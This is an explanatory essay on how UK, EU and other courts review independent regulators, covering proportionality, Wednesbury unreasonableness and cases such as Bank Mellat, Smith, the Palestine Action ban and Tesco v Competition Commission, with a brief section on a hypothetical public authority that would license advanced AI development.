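# Proportionality review of independent regulators in European and Commonwealth courts

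## What does a court check when it reviews a regulator?

Judges use proportionality review to decide whether a public body has used more power than its purpose called for. Jud Mathews (2017), in *Proportionality Review in Administrative Law*, traces its modern form to the police law of nineteenth-century Prussia. Courts in Germany, the European Union, the UK and several other Commonwealth countries now apply some version of it to public bodies, including independent regulators.

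An independent regulator is a public body with legal powers over an industry or activity. Ministers cannot freely direct its decisions or dismiss its heads. Examples include Ofcom, which regulates British broadcasting and telecoms, and the European Central Bank in its role as supervisor of the euro area's large banks. The UK has around 90 regulators of all kinds, according to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024). Their independence is a matter of degree. Ministers appoint the boards and, for some regulators, set the budget. A former chair of the UK's financial conduct regulator told the committee that central government can in effect starve a regulator of money if it sets the budget.

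### Why legislatures create them, and what that leaves to courts

Politicians do not usually give power away, but they may have several reasons to delegate it to independent regulators. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, considered two explanations in a comparison of 17 countries and seven sectors. The first is credible commitment. A company that lays a water main to last forty years wants to know that the pricing rules will outlast the next election. A minister can break a promise to keep those rules, and giving the decision to someone else makes the promise harder to break. The second is that a government that fears losing office may delegate a policy so that its successors cannot easily change it. Witnesses to the Lords committee added a third motive, which is to keep industry lobbyists from influencing ministers. Most member countries of the OECD, a group of mainly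 rich democracies, have now given the economic regulation of network industries such as energy and telecoms to independent bodies.

Independence weakens a regulator's link to voters, who, as one campaign group told the Lords committee, "can't vote out bad regulators". Parliament is supposed to hold regulators to account instead, but the committee found its scrutiny reactive and piecemeal. The committee's chapter on accountability deals with the courts in a footnote. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in *If interpreted strictly, the framework for the European Banking Union does not…* (2019), treated the weaker link as a constitutional problem. It held that the independence of bank supervisors lowers their democratic legitimation, that this needs a justification, and that safeguards have to make up for it. Judicial review, a court's check on whether a public decision was lawful, is one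 of those safeguards.

Courts check regulators in place of voters, although most judges are unelected too. They can hold a regulator to the powers and purposes that the legislature gave it, but they have no mandate to run the industry for the regulator. Much of the law described below comes from courts' attempts to enforce those limits without taking over the regulator's job.

The United States now has fewer independent regulators. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, the competition and consumer agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overruled a precedent from 1935. The central bank has so far been an exception. On the same day, Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme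 Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in post while she contests her dismissal. The tests US courts apply to an agency's decisions do not depend on who can dismiss its head, so they remain worth comparing.

### Law, fact and judgement

In an invented case, an inspector finds a cracked drain in a restaurant kitchen, with waste water on the floor. The local council, which has a statutory power to close food premises that pose "an imminent risk to health", closes the restaurant until further notice. The owner thinks an order to repair the drain would have been enough, and sues. The court would ask the same questions about the council's decision as it would about an independent regulator's.

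Some of the dispute may be about law, such as whether "imminent" covers a risk that would take a month to make anyone ill. Some may be about fact, such as whether the drain was cracked and whether the water came near any food. The rest is about judgement, which lawyers call "discretion". The question there is whether closure was the right response, given what the statute means and what the inspector found.

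Courts apply different standards to questions of law and questions of fact. Paul Craig, in *Varying Intensity of Judicial Review*, describes the English default on law as a correctness test, under which judges decide for themselves what the words mean. On facts they are more reserved, and generally ask whether the evidence could support the finding. This standard of review differs from the standard of proof that the regulator must apply, as Craig illustrates with a ban on a chemical. If a statute allows a ban only where harm is probable, the regulator must decide whether harm is probable. The court instead asks, for instance, whether the regulator had substantial evidence for that conclusion, so a judge who doubts that the chemical is harmful can still uphold the ban.

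The tests differ in how a court reviews the regulator's judgement. Judicial review also differs here from a merits appeal, in which a court or tribunal may ask whether the decision was right and substitute its own. Legislatures provide merits appeals against some regulators but not others. On a merits appeal, the tribunal could read the inspector's report, conclude that allowing a fortnight to mend the drain was better than closure, and make that order itself. On judicial review, a judge might think the closure was a mistake and still have to let it stand.

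### The four stages of proportionality

Mathews sets out the standard model in four stages, though some courts treat the first as a preliminary and count three. The court works through the stages in order, and a measure that fails any of them is unlawful.

The court first checks whether the authority may lawfully pursue the measure's aim. Protecting diners from illness is a lawful aim, but clearing a restaurant's site for a favoured developer is not. Few measures fail this test.

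The court next checks suitability, which means that the measure must help to achieve the aim. This test is also easy to meet. Closing a kitchen stops its food from making people ill, so closure passes the test even if the council cannot show that it was the best method available.

Necessity is much harder to satisfy. The court asks whether a measure less burdensome to the owner would have achieved the objective. The obvious candidate is a repair order, perhaps with a ban on using that part of the kitchen until it is repaired. UK courts take their version of the four-stage test from Lord Reed's judgment in the 2013 case of Bank Mellat, according to the judgment in *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*, on vLex. In that version, a milder measure counts against the authority only if it would not unacceptably compromise the objective. An owner who had already ignored two repair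 orders would struggle to argue for a third. Without that history, the closure probably fails at this stage. The Prussian Supreme Administrative Court reached much the same result in an 1886 case that Mathews retells. The police had shut a shop because its owner supplied brandy without a licence. Only the brandy was unlawful, so closing the whole shop went further than enforcing the licence rule required.

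If no milder measure would work, the court turns to balance, or proportionality in the strict sense, and weighs what the measure achieves against the harm it does to the people affected. Suppose the drain cannot be mended without demolishing the building, the risk is a rare and mild stomach upset, and closure will bankrupt the family. The council had no gentler way to remove the risk, but it may still lose because removing so small a risk does not justify bankrupting the family. Mathews acknowledges that judges cannot avoid policy assessments and value judgements at this stage. Perhaps for that reason, some judges avoid the stage. Young and de Búrca, in *Proportionality*, report two Italian scholars' finding that the EU's Court of Justice often does not reach it.

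### The other tests

Under Wednesbury unreasonableness, the traditional English test, the owner wins only by showing that no reasonable council could have closed the restaurant. The EU courts apply the manifest error test to complex technical or economic judgements, and overturn them only if they are plainly wrong or lack a sound factual basis. Under hard-look review, which the US Supreme Court endorsed in State Farm (1983), a court checks whether an agency examined the relevant evidence, considered obvious alternatives and explained its choice rationally.

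Under hard-look review, a council would probably lose if it had never considered a repair order, but would probably win if it had considered one and recorded a sensible reason for rejecting it. Under proportionality, it might lose even with a sensible reason, because the court reviews the outcome as well as the reasoning. Young and de Búrca list this concern with outcomes as the first mark of proportionality, though they concede that it is not present in every legal system.

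### Intensity of review

The choice among these tests does not settle most cases. Any of them can be strict or lenient in practice, depending on how closely the judges look, which lawyers call the intensity of review.

Craig's comparison of England and America shows that courts can apply similar tests with different strictness. He finds that the faults that condemn a decision under American hard-look review are close to the full list English lawyers already had under Wednesbury, yet American review is stricter. Craig attributes the difference to US judges being readier to make an agency produce evidence and reasons, while English judges worry that doing so would lengthen cases and overburden the courts. EU review for manifest error has also become stricter in some areas, although the wording of the test has not changed. EU judges at first looked for an error both extreme and obvious on the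 face of the decision, and disposed of most challenges briefly. They now examine the reasoning in detail in cases about fundamental rights, competition and the regulation of risk.

Courts can apply proportionality just as flexibly. Mathews, drawing partly on legal scholar Cora Chan's survey of UK human-rights cases, lists ways they soften the test. Judges may merge its stages into one loose question about "fair balance". They may accept the authority's word that nothing milder would work, or require the challenger to prove that something would. They may also intervene only when a measure is *manifestly* disproportionate. EU courts take this last approach to complex policy choices, though Young and de Búrca note that they often compensate by checking the reasons and evidence more closely.

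In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered sanctions that froze a British citizen's assets worldwide as part of the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The majority held that judges must decide for themselves whether such a measure is proportionate. They then gave ministers wide latitude, accepted that a plausible contribution to the aim was enough, and upheld the freeze. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought that judges abdicate their responsibility when they defer to the government on whether a measure strikes a fair balance. Courts defer most on foreign policy in wartime, so the case shows how light the test can become but is not a reliable guide to how courts would review a regulator's decision.

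In the restaurant example, one judge applies proportionality but takes the council's word that a repair order would have failed, and asks only whether closure was manifestly excessive. The owner would do better in front of a second judge who applies a reasonableness test but wants the inspector's notes, the council's record of what else it considered and an explanation for every gap.

The legal scholar Marcus Teo opposes using a weaker version of proportionality in some fields. He argues that a court must itself believe a measure to be suitable, necessary and fairly balanced before upholding it. Craig replies that the legal standard determines what the court must form a belief about. If the question is whether a measure is manifestly disproportionate, a judge can decide that question independently. Craig's answer seems logically right and fits what courts do, but it does not resolve Teo's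 practical worry, because a judge who applies the weaker version can uphold a measure without finding it necessary.

### What a court can order

A court that finds a decision unlawful will normally quash it, so that it loses its legal effect. Often the court also sends the matter back to the regulator for a new, lawful decision, which is called remittal (remand in the United States). On judicial review, the court substitutes its own decision only in exceptional cases.

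How much the owner gains depends on why the court quashed the closure. If the council overlooked the option of a repair order, it can now consider one, reject it with reasons and close the kitchen again. If the court held the closure itself disproportionate, the council cannot reissue it on the same facts. In England, an owner who proves an error may still get nothing, because judges must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the error.

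A case takes months, and a closed restaurant may go out of business before it ends, so the most valuable order is often interim suspension, which stops the decision from taking effect until judgment. English judges ask whether there is a serious issue to try and whether granting or refusing suspension would cause greater harm. In the EU courts, a challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, and an applicant seeking suspension has to show urgency as well as an arguable case. In Germany, a challenge to an official order ordinarily does suspend it, unless a statute or the authority itself makes the order enforceable at once, as the authority surely would if there were sewage on a kitchen floor.

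### The AGI authority

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. An AGI authority, as the term is used here, is a hypothetical independent public body that licenses, restricts, halts or itself runs the development of the most capable AI systems. No such body exists. If a legislature created one, its decisions might include:

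- granting or refusing a licence to train a system above some threshold of computing power, or attaching conditions such as safety tests and security measures;
- ordering a company to stop a training run already under way, or to withdraw a system from use;
- demanding information and sending in inspectors;
- writing the general rules, including the threshold itself;
- fining those who break them;
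- receiving a warning about a dangerous system and deciding to do nothing;
- where it runs development itself, choosing when to start training a new system, who may use it and whether to release it.

A court could sort any of these into law, fact and judgement, as it would with the drain, but the proportions would differ. An inspector can look at a crack, whereas the danger of a half-trained AI system is largely a forecast, and experts may disagree about it. Interim orders would also be awkward, because if a judge suspended a stop order for the months before trial, the company could finish training the system, and a later ruling that the authority had been right could not undo that.

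## When do UK courts apply Wednesbury, and when proportionality?

UK courts apply proportionality when a public body interferes with a right under the European Convention on Human Rights, when it goes back on a clear promise or its own policy, and when a statute requires it to act proportionately. In most other cases they review the body's judgement for Wednesbury unreasonableness. Judges developed this untidy division case by case over some eighty years.

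### Wednesbury and its critics

The older test is named after a 1947 case about Sunday cinema. An Act of 1932 let local councils license cinemas to open on Sundays, on whatever conditions they thought fit. The council in Wednesbury, a town in the English Midlands, barred children under fifteen, even with an adult. The cinema's owner challenged the condition as unreasonable, and the Court of Appeal rejected the claim. Lord Greene said that judges could intervene if a council had misread its powers, relied on irrelevant matters or ignored relevant ones. Otherwise, they could quash only a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have reached it, such as sacking a teacher for having red hair. The Wednesbury condition was far from that unreasonable, because the council was concerned about children's welfare.

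In 1984 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided the GCHQ case, in which trade unions challenged a ban on union membership at the government's electronic intelligence agency. The unions lost on national security grounds. In his judgment, Lord Diplock sorted judicial review into three grounds: illegality, procedural impropriety and irrationality. Irrationality was his name for Wednesbury, and it covered decisions that defied logic or "accepted moral standards" so badly that no sensible person could have made them. He said English courts might one day add proportionality, since several other European countries already used it.

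Three years later Jeffrey Jowell, a law professor, and Anthony Lester, a barrister, published *Beyond Wednesbury*, an article attacking the test. The appeal judge Rabinder Singh took it as the starting point for his March 2026 lecture, *Substantive Principles of Administrative Law*. Jowell and Lester thought the test inadequate, because an honest court ought to explain what makes a decision unreasonable, and unrealistic, because if judges took it literally only officials who had taken leave of their senses would lose. They also thought it circular, and compared it to a law that allows the demolition of unfit houses and then defines "unfit" as a state that no fit house could be in.

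Jowell and Lester wanted judges to name the principle, such as proportionality, that a decision had breached. They did not want courts to take over questions of fact or policy, and they would have kept unreasonableness as a fallback. They answered the worry that their principles would encourage judges to meddle by arguing that a vague test makes it easier for judges to hide their own preferences. Singh observes that some would doubt whether clearer principles keep those preferences out.

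The House of Lords initially declined to adopt proportionality in Brind (1991), though Lord Roskill thought the courts might adopt it later. Journalists had challenged a government order that stopped broadcasters from airing the voices of people speaking for the IRA and other banned groups in Northern Ireland. Lord Bridge described the court's role as a "secondary judgment". The minister decides whether the public interest justifies a restriction on free speech, and the court asks only whether a reasonable minister could have thought so.

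### The armed forces ban

The Court of Appeal's 1995 decision in Smith did the most to discredit this approach. Three men and a woman had lost their careers under a policy that excluded all gay people from the armed forces. Sir Thomas Bingham accepted that the more seriously a decision interferes with human rights, the more justification a court should require. But in the end he still asked whether the decision lay outside the range open to a reasonable decision-maker. Parliament and the ministry's professional advisers had supported the ban, and the court could not call it unreasonable.

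Two of the four, Jeanette Smith and Graeme Grady, took their case to the European Court of Human Rights and won in 1999. The court accepted that keeping the forces effective was a legitimate aim, but found that the problems the government predicted came entirely from the hostility of heterosexual personnel, which could no more justify the ban than hostility towards people of another race could. As Singh relates, it also held that English judicial review set the threshold so high that the Court of Appeal could not really consider whether the ban met a pressing social need or was proportionate to its aims. The applicants had therefore lacked an effective remedy at home. The government lifted the ban in January 2000.

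Smith is the standard example of the choice of test changing the result, but the two courts also had different evidence. The Strasbourg judges drew much of their reasoning about hostility from a 1996 Ministry of Defence report on the policy, which did not exist when the Court of Appeal ruled. Attitudes have changed too. Singh doubts that an English court would uphold the ban today, even on reasonableness alone. He says the same of a council's policy of dismissing women teachers when they married, which judges upheld in 1926. But the criticism of the English threshold does not depend on the later evidence, and it showed that the UK could not rely on Wednesbury to protect Convention rights.

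### The Human Rights Act and Bank Mellat

By then Parliament had already passed the Human Rights Act 1998, which came into force in October 2000. The Act makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a Convention right unless an Act of Parliament leaves it no choice. Some of these rights, such as freedom from torture, are absolute. Many others, including privacy, free expression and property, allow proportionate restrictions, so judges had to start assessing proportionality.

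The courts also had to decide whether to review an authority's reasoning or the outcome. In Denbigh High School (2006), a pupil challenged her school's refusal to let her wear a jilbab, a long loose gown. The Court of Appeal ruled against the school because the school had not asked itself the right questions about her religious freedom. The House of Lords reversed that ruling and held that a court should look at whether the outcome breaches the right, however well or badly the authority reasoned. But judges give an authority's view less weight if it never considered the right. The focus on outcomes can also allow an authority to rely on later evidence. In Shvidler, a Russian sanctions case where ministers had kept the measures under review, the UK Supreme Court considered the evidence they had produced right up to the hearings, not only what they knew when they first acted.

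In Bank Mellat (No 2), the 2013 case that set out the four-stage test, the Supreme Court applied the test to a 2009 Treasury order. The order required every financial business in the UK to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because the bank had provided services to companies linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The bank challenged the order as a breach of its property rights. All the justices accepted that obstructing a nuclear weapons programme was a good enough aim, but the majority did not accept that it justified singling out this bank. Lord Sumption reasoned that any bank that finances foreign trade may unknowingly serve a weapons buyer, yet the Treasury had shut out Bank Mellat and left comparable Iranian banks free to use London's markets. He found the choice arbitrary and the damage to the bank out of proportion to anything the order could be expected to achieve.

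The bank won this point by five votes to four. Lord Reed, who dissented, applied the test but deferred more to the Treasury's view of how to contain the risk, and would have upheld the order. The bank also won on procedure. Public Law for Everyone's *The High Court’s judgment in the Palestine Action case* (2026), a post on a constitutional law blog, notes that the court held the Treasury should first have let the bank answer the concerns about it.

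### Where each test applies now

Companies have Convention rights as well as individuals, so these rights cover more of a regulator's work than they otherwise would. In Tre Traktörer (1989), a Swedish restaurant company lost its licence to serve alcohol. The Strasbourg court treated the withdrawal as an interference with the company's property but found it proportionate, so the company lost on that point. A court will therefore probably apply proportionality when a British regulator revokes a valuable licence, though not necessarily strictly.

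Courts may also apply proportionality when a public authority breaks a promise. In Coughlan (1999), a health authority had told a severely disabled woman that she could live in a particular care home for as long as she chose, and then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held the closure unlawful and said that judges must decide for themselves whether breaking such a promise is so unfair as to be a misuse of power. In Nadarajah (2005), Lord Justice Laws recast the question as one of proportionality. An authority may depart from its promise or settled practice only if the law obliges it to or if doing so is a proportionate response to some public need. Singh notes that the Supreme Court has since endorsed this approach, and regards it as proof that English law recognises proportionality outside human rights and European law.

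The promise has to be clear and unqualified. A published policy can count as such a promise, and judges decide for themselves what the policy means. An authority may also have to justify departing from a policy even if the person affected had never heard of it. These rules matter for regulators because many of them issue long guidance on how they will use their powers. Purely internal policies, which govern how a body runs its own affairs, do not bind it in this way.

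Some statutes expressly require proportionality. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a warrant to intercept communications only after concluding that the interception is necessary and proportionate. The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom only to have regard to the principle that regulation should be proportionate, which leaves Ofcom more room to weigh that principle against its other duties. EU membership also used to require proportionality review in some cases, such as Lumsdon (2015), which concerned the regulation of barristers. Parliament removed the EU's general principles from domestic law at the end of 2023.

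Outside these areas the formal test is still unreasonableness, but judges have made it more flexible. Kennedy (2014) began when a journalist asked the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, for documents from its inquiries into a charitable appeal. He lost in the Supreme Court, but Lord Mance said that the common law no longer applies one rigid standard of irrationality to every case, and that how closely a court looks depends on what is at stake. He thought a court would review the commission's refusal about as closely under common-law principles as under proportionality, but that proportionality had the advantage of giving the review structure.

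Pham (2015) concerned a Vietnamese-born man whom the Home Secretary had stripped of British citizenship on suspicion of terrorism. The Supreme Court decided the appeal by ruling that this had not made him stateless. Several justices added that losing citizenship is so serious that a court should examine the reasons closely, whether it applies Wednesbury reasonableness or proportionality. Lord Reed kept the two tests distinct, saying that judges may require a strong justification under reasonableness review without making proportionality a ground of review for every decision.

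Later the same year, in Keyu, relatives of villagers shot by British soldiers at Batang Kali in colonial Malaya in 1948 asked the Supreme Court to replace Wednesbury with proportionality altogether. Ministers had refused to hold a public inquiry into the killings. The five justices did not rule on the argument. Singh explains that they thought the change could have such profound constitutional consequences that only a panel of nine could decide. They saw no point in convening one, because the relatives would have lost under proportionality too. Lady Hale, dissenting, would have quashed the refusal as unreasonable under Wednesbury.

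No panel of nine has taken up the question. In his lecture, Singh says that proportionality is still not, as such, a principle of domestic administrative law, but he thinks that reasonableness increasingly serves the same purpose and can be just as powerful in the right context. He fairly describes what judges can do with the reasonableness test, but a claimant cannot count on a judge using it that way. Under proportionality, the authority has to justify an interference with a right once the claimant has shown it, whereas under Wednesbury the claimant has to show that the decision was unreasonable, and much depends on whether the judge thinks the subject important enough to scrutinise closely.

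### The ban on Palestine Action

A case still before the Supreme Court shows how far judges can disagree while using the same test. In July 2025 the Home Secretary's ban on Palestine Action took effect under the Terrorism Act 2000. The group campaigns mainly against Elbit, an arms company, and its members had damaged business premises and sprayed paint on two military aircraft. The Act's definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property for a political cause. Inviting support for a banned group is a crime, and The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports that police have arrested more than 3,000 people since the ban. Huda Ammori, a co-founder, argued that the ban disproportionately restricted free speech and peaceful assembly.

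She won in February 2026 before three judges of the Divisional Court, part of the High Court. They accepted that national security and protecting other people's rights were legitimate aims, and that the ban would serve them. They rejected the argument that the minister should have left the group's targets to seek civil remedies. The ban failed at the last stage, fair balance. Very few of the group's actions had amounted to terrorism (three out of 385 over five years, according to her lawyers), and prosecutors could use the ordinary criminal law against those few. The judges also held that the minister had breached her own policy on when to ban a group by counting the practical advantages a ban gives the police.

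Five Court of Appeal judges reversed both rulings in June. In *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), they assessed proportionality afresh because of the case's social and political importance. On necessity, Ammori had suggested milder measures, including injunctions, asset freezes and ordinary prosecutions. The judges answered that prosecution usually comes after the damage, and that none of the alternatives would disrupt the organisation as a whole. On fair balance, they accepted that the ban would deter some people from lawful protest, but gave more weight to the experts' view that the group's attacks were becoming more serious. They also held that the Home Secretary was best placed to judge the future risk.

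The two courts differed mainly in how much latitude they gave the minister. The Divisional Court had allowed her "some latitude" when it struck the balance. The Court of Appeal thought this a material understatement and gave her a wide margin at every stage. But because she had no special expertise in how the ban would affect individuals, it gave her view extra weight only on the public interest. The appeal judges also considered everything the group did, whereas the lower court had counted only acts of terrorism, and they no longer had a breach of policy to hold against the minister.

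Public Law for Everyone criticised the Divisional Court for saying that it gave the minister latitude but not showing how. The same post complained that the Supreme Court has recently tended towards the opposite fault, in which judges say they are forming their own view and then mostly adopt the government's. Both faults are hard to detect, because a judgment can recite all four stages of the proportionality test correctly without making clear how much weight the court gave the minister's opinion.

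The appeal judges gave two reasons for deferring to the Home Secretary: her department's expertise in security and her accountability to the public. An independent regulator can claim expertise in its own field, but it is far less accountable to the public.

The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Ammori) v Secretary of State* (2026) records that Ammori obtained permission to appeal only on free expression and assembly, so the ruling on the minister's policy stands. Five justices heard the case on 4 and 5 November 2026 and had not ruled by early December. The panel includes Lord Reed and Lord Sales, who were in the *Shvidler* majority that favoured wide latitude, but not Lord Leggatt, who dissented.

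### Should proportionality replace Wednesbury?

Paul Craig is the best-known advocate of proportionality as a general ground of review. He argues that judges already weigh and balance when they assess whether a decision is unreasonable, a point Lord Mance adopted in Kennedy. If so, they should do it in stages that everyone can follow. The authority then knows in advance what it must justify, and the losing side can see which step went against it. Craig does not think this would turn judges into administrators, because they can apply the stages lightly where the subject calls for it.

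In *Proportionality and Incommensurability* (2014), the Oxford legal philosopher Timothy Endicott examines the balancing stage, where a judge may have to weigh one family's privacy against a small gain in public safety. The two have no common unit of measurement, so talk of balance can make a choice look like a calculation. Craig's supporters can answer that Wednesbury does not avoid this difficulty, since nobody can place a decision outside the reasonable range without some sense of what matters more. The difficulty is also much smaller at the necessity stage, where a court can often find that a milder measure would work as well, without ranking privacy above safety. Endicott accepts that people can choose reasonably between things they cannot measure. His remaining objection is about who should choose, because judges would do so more often if proportionality applied generally.

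Before he joined the Supreme Court, Philip Sales argued in *Rationality, Proportionality and the Development of the Law* (2013) that when Parliament gives a discretion to a minister or a regulator, it means that body to make the choice. Parliament asked judges to assess proportionality when it passed the Human Rights Act, but only for the rights in the Act. Judges who extended the test to everything else would, on his argument, be enlarging their own power without a mandate from Parliament. One reply is that judges developed Wednesbury without a mandate too, and Parliament has always been free to change it. Another is that judges can apply proportionality and still protect that discretion by giving the decision-maker latitude. But if they give enough latitude to meet Sales's concern, claimants may gain little from the new test beyond a better-organised judgment.

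Jason Varuhas objects in *Against Unification* (2015) that the two tests have different functions. Proportionality protects a person's rights, so a court first finds an interference and then asks the state to justify it. Much judicial review doesn't start from an interference with rights. The relatives in Keyu wanted ministers to hold an inquiry, and it is hard to say what a court should weigh against a refusal. Varuhas sees ordinary review as mainly a way to keep public bodies to their public purposes.

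The usual reply is that courts already apply proportionality to interests that are not rights, such as when a public body breaks a promise. English judges also did something close to it long before the Human Rights Act. In Hook (1976), the Court of Appeal quashed a council's lifetime ban on a Barnsley market trader who had urinated in a side street, partly because the punishment was excessive. Hook supports applying proportionality to penalties and lost licences, where an identifiable person bears the burden. It gives little support for applying it to decisions about how to divide a budget or which of a thousand complaints to investigate, and on those Varuhas's argument seems stronger.

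In *Proportionality, Deference, Wednesbury* (2008), the New Zealand scholar Michael Taggart proposed a compromise in which courts would apply proportionality in cases about rights and a restrained form of unreasonableness in the rest. English law looks roughly like this today. Craig replied that the line is hard to draw and does not match what matters to people. Human rights law protects a company's interest in its liquor licence, for instance, while the justices in Pham had to turn to the common law to explain why a man's citizenship deserved close scrutiny. Legitimate expectations also fit the division badly, because courts can apply proportionality to a broken promise even though the person had no right to what the authority promised.

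## How closely do UK courts check expert regulators?

A company that challenges an expert regulator in the UK rarely persuades a court that the regulator's judgement was wrong. It has a better chance if it can show that the regulator left something important out of its analysis. Even then, it usually wins only a new decision from the same regulator, which may reach the same answer.

### Who decides what "substantial" means?

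Judges normally decide questions of law for themselves, but in 1993 the House of Lords let a regulator apply a vague statutory term largely as it saw fit. After the government deregulated bus services in the mid-1980s, bus companies began buying one another. One purchase gave South Yorkshire Transport an effective monopoly in its region, and a minister asked the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, then the UK's merger regulator, to investigate. The Fair Trading Act 1973 allowed an investigation only if the merger affected "a substantial part of the United Kingdom".

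The commission took "substantial" to mean real or important rather than nominal. The area was small in size and population, but the commission thought its social and political significance made up for that. It went ahead, and recommended that the company sell what it had bought. The company objected that less than 5% of the national market could not be substantial, and that an economic regulator should not consider social and political factors.

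The first judge to hear the case agreed that the area was too small, but in *Regina v Monopolies and Mergers Commission, ex parte South Yorkshire Transport Ltd*, the House of Lords ruled for the commission. Lord Mustill warned against giving an imprecise word false precision. The area did not have to be large, but it had to matter enough to be worth considering under the Act. Rational people could disagree about whether a particular area qualified, so a court could overrule the commission only if the commission's answer was too aberrant to count as rational. The Lords therefore applied a test close to the Wednesbury standard to a question about the limits of the regulator's own power.

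Willis (2025), in *A reappraisal of deference to expert regulators*, argues that the judges in South Yorkshire Transport deferred too much to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission. He wrote after the US Supreme Court had abandoned Chevron deference, its rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. South Yorkshire Transport is often described as the British equivalent, and Willis thinks it now looks just as hard to defend. On his reading, the commission's definition of "substantial" was an ordinary legal threshold for screening out trivial cases, which judges could have applied without any economics. The commission itself used little economics, relying instead on the area's social and political significance, although the usual reason for deferring to a merger regulator is that it understands markets. And because "substantial" was there to limit the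 commission's power, the ruling let the commission decide how far that power extended.

Defenders of the ruling reply that the Lords did decide what the phrase meant, and left the commission to decide only whether the facts fitted it. Willis accepts that this would be a sensible rule in general, but thinks it fails here because an area "worth considering" is such a loose description that the regulator ended up deciding nearly everything. He also doubts that regulators are technicians working out correct answers. He argues that they make choices reflecting their own view of the public interest, often with little political accountability, and that courts should therefore check their decisions more closely.

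Paul Daly, another administrative lawyer, would by contrast extend the Lords' approach to regulators' interpretations of statutes in general. Neither view has prevailed so far. No court has overruled South Yorkshire Transport, but textbook writers have struggled to reconcile it with the rest of the law, and Craig treats it as an exception for similar circumstances. Willis's example shows how far UK courts can defer to regulators on questions of law, but he leaves open how often they do so.

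### Tesco and the supermarket planning test

Challenges to competition regulators now go first to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist body in which a judge usually sits with two members who need not be lawyers. Some statutes let it hear appeals on the merits, and others confine it to judicial review. Its best-known judicial review of a regulator's remedy is *Tesco plc v Competition Commission* (2009), which concerned a proposal to limit the growth of supermarkets in towns where one chain was already dominant.

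The Competition Commission, which had by then replaced the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, spent almost two years investigating the grocery trade. It gathered data on more than 14,000 stores and concluded in April 2008 that competition mostly worked well. But about 27% of the larger stores, 495 in all, were in highly concentrated local markets. The Commission defined these as areas with no more than three large grocery chains within a ten-minute drive, where one chain had over 60% of the grocery floor space. It estimated that weak local competition earned the chains an extra £105 million to £125 million a year.

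The Competition Commission proposed several remedies, including limits on land deals that kept rivals out. It also recommended that ministers add a "competition test" to the planning system. A chain that wanted to open or extend a store of more than 1,000 square metres would pass if it was new to the area, if at least four large chains would trade there, or if it would still have less than 60% of the floor space. Otherwise the Office of Fair Trading, another competition regulator at the time, would advise the local council to refuse permission. The council could override that advice only in exceptional cases and on clear evidence.

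Tesco accepted all the Commission's findings of fact and challenged only this test. In one of the hypothetical examples it used to explain its objection, chain A has 2,000 square metres in a town, chains B and C have 1,000 each, and A sees enough demand to add another 2,000. That would give A 4,000 of the town's 6,000 square metres, or 67%, so it would fail the test. A could add just under 1,000 and stay below the limit. The other 1,000 would be built only if B, C or a newcomer found a site and thought such a small development was worthwhile.

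If the test blocks a retailer's development and no other retailer builds instead, shoppers lose the space, choice and newer facilities that the development would have provided. The Commission knew there was some risk of this. It called the test "mechanistic" and, partly to avoid blocking useful developments, chose a limit of 60% rather than the 50% that two of its six panel members wanted. But it did not assess how large the remaining risk was. It calculated that the test would prevent development at 24% of the relevant larger stores. This figure does not measure the share of planned developments that would be blocked or what shoppers would lose, but the tribunal used it to show that the possible loss was too big to dismiss as trivial.

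The Commission's main defence was that a rival would step in wherever the test blocked the dominant chain. Other supermarkets told the tribunal they were keen to expand. But the Commission had not set out this reasoning in its 270-page report, and some of its own findings suggested that rivals might not step in. Of 186 stores that had faced one large competitor or none in 2000, 160 were still in that position six years later, even though many of the areas had enough people to support another store. The planning rules that had kept rivals out would also stay in place.

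The tribunal held that the Commission could not rely on an assumption so open to doubt without examining it, and could not make up for that omission with arguments in court. It did not decide who was right about the rivals, because on judicial review that was a question for the Commission.

### Weighing a benefit that nobody had estimated

Tesco's other argument concerned the benefits of the test. The Enterprise Act 2002 referred only to a solution that was "reasonable and practicable", but the Commission accepted that its remedies had to be proportionate because its own guidelines required it. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide whether English common law would have imposed proportionality anyway. It took its version of proportionality from EU case law, and the questions it asked are close to the stages later set out in Bank Mellat.

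The Commission had compared the cost of running the test, £6 million to £8 million a year, with the full £105 million to £125 million that the chains were earning from weak competition. This comparison made sense only if the test and the other remedies would remove all or most of that harm, but the Commission had not estimated how much they would remove or when. It said in its report only that they would address the problem "over time". The tribunal pointed out that nobody can weigh a measure's costs against its aim without knowing how far the measure will achieve it.

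Peter Roth, the Commission's barrister, argued that the test would be worth more than it cost to run if it opened up just 30 of the 495 concentrated markets. The Commission had estimated that a store facing little or no competition earned about £300,000 a year in extra profit, so the gain from 30 markets would be about £9 million a year. The tribunal was not persuaded, because the Commission had not found that even one of those markets was ready for a new competitor and so had no basis for assuming that 30 would get one within a reasonable time. The tribunal added that if shoppers had to wait years for a replacement store, the £6 million to £8 million figure understated the cost.

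Roth also argued that any estimate of the benefits would be meaningless, because stores open, close and change their plans all the time. The tribunal did not rule on whether that was true. If it was, the Commission should have taken the uncertainty into account in its decision, but it had not.

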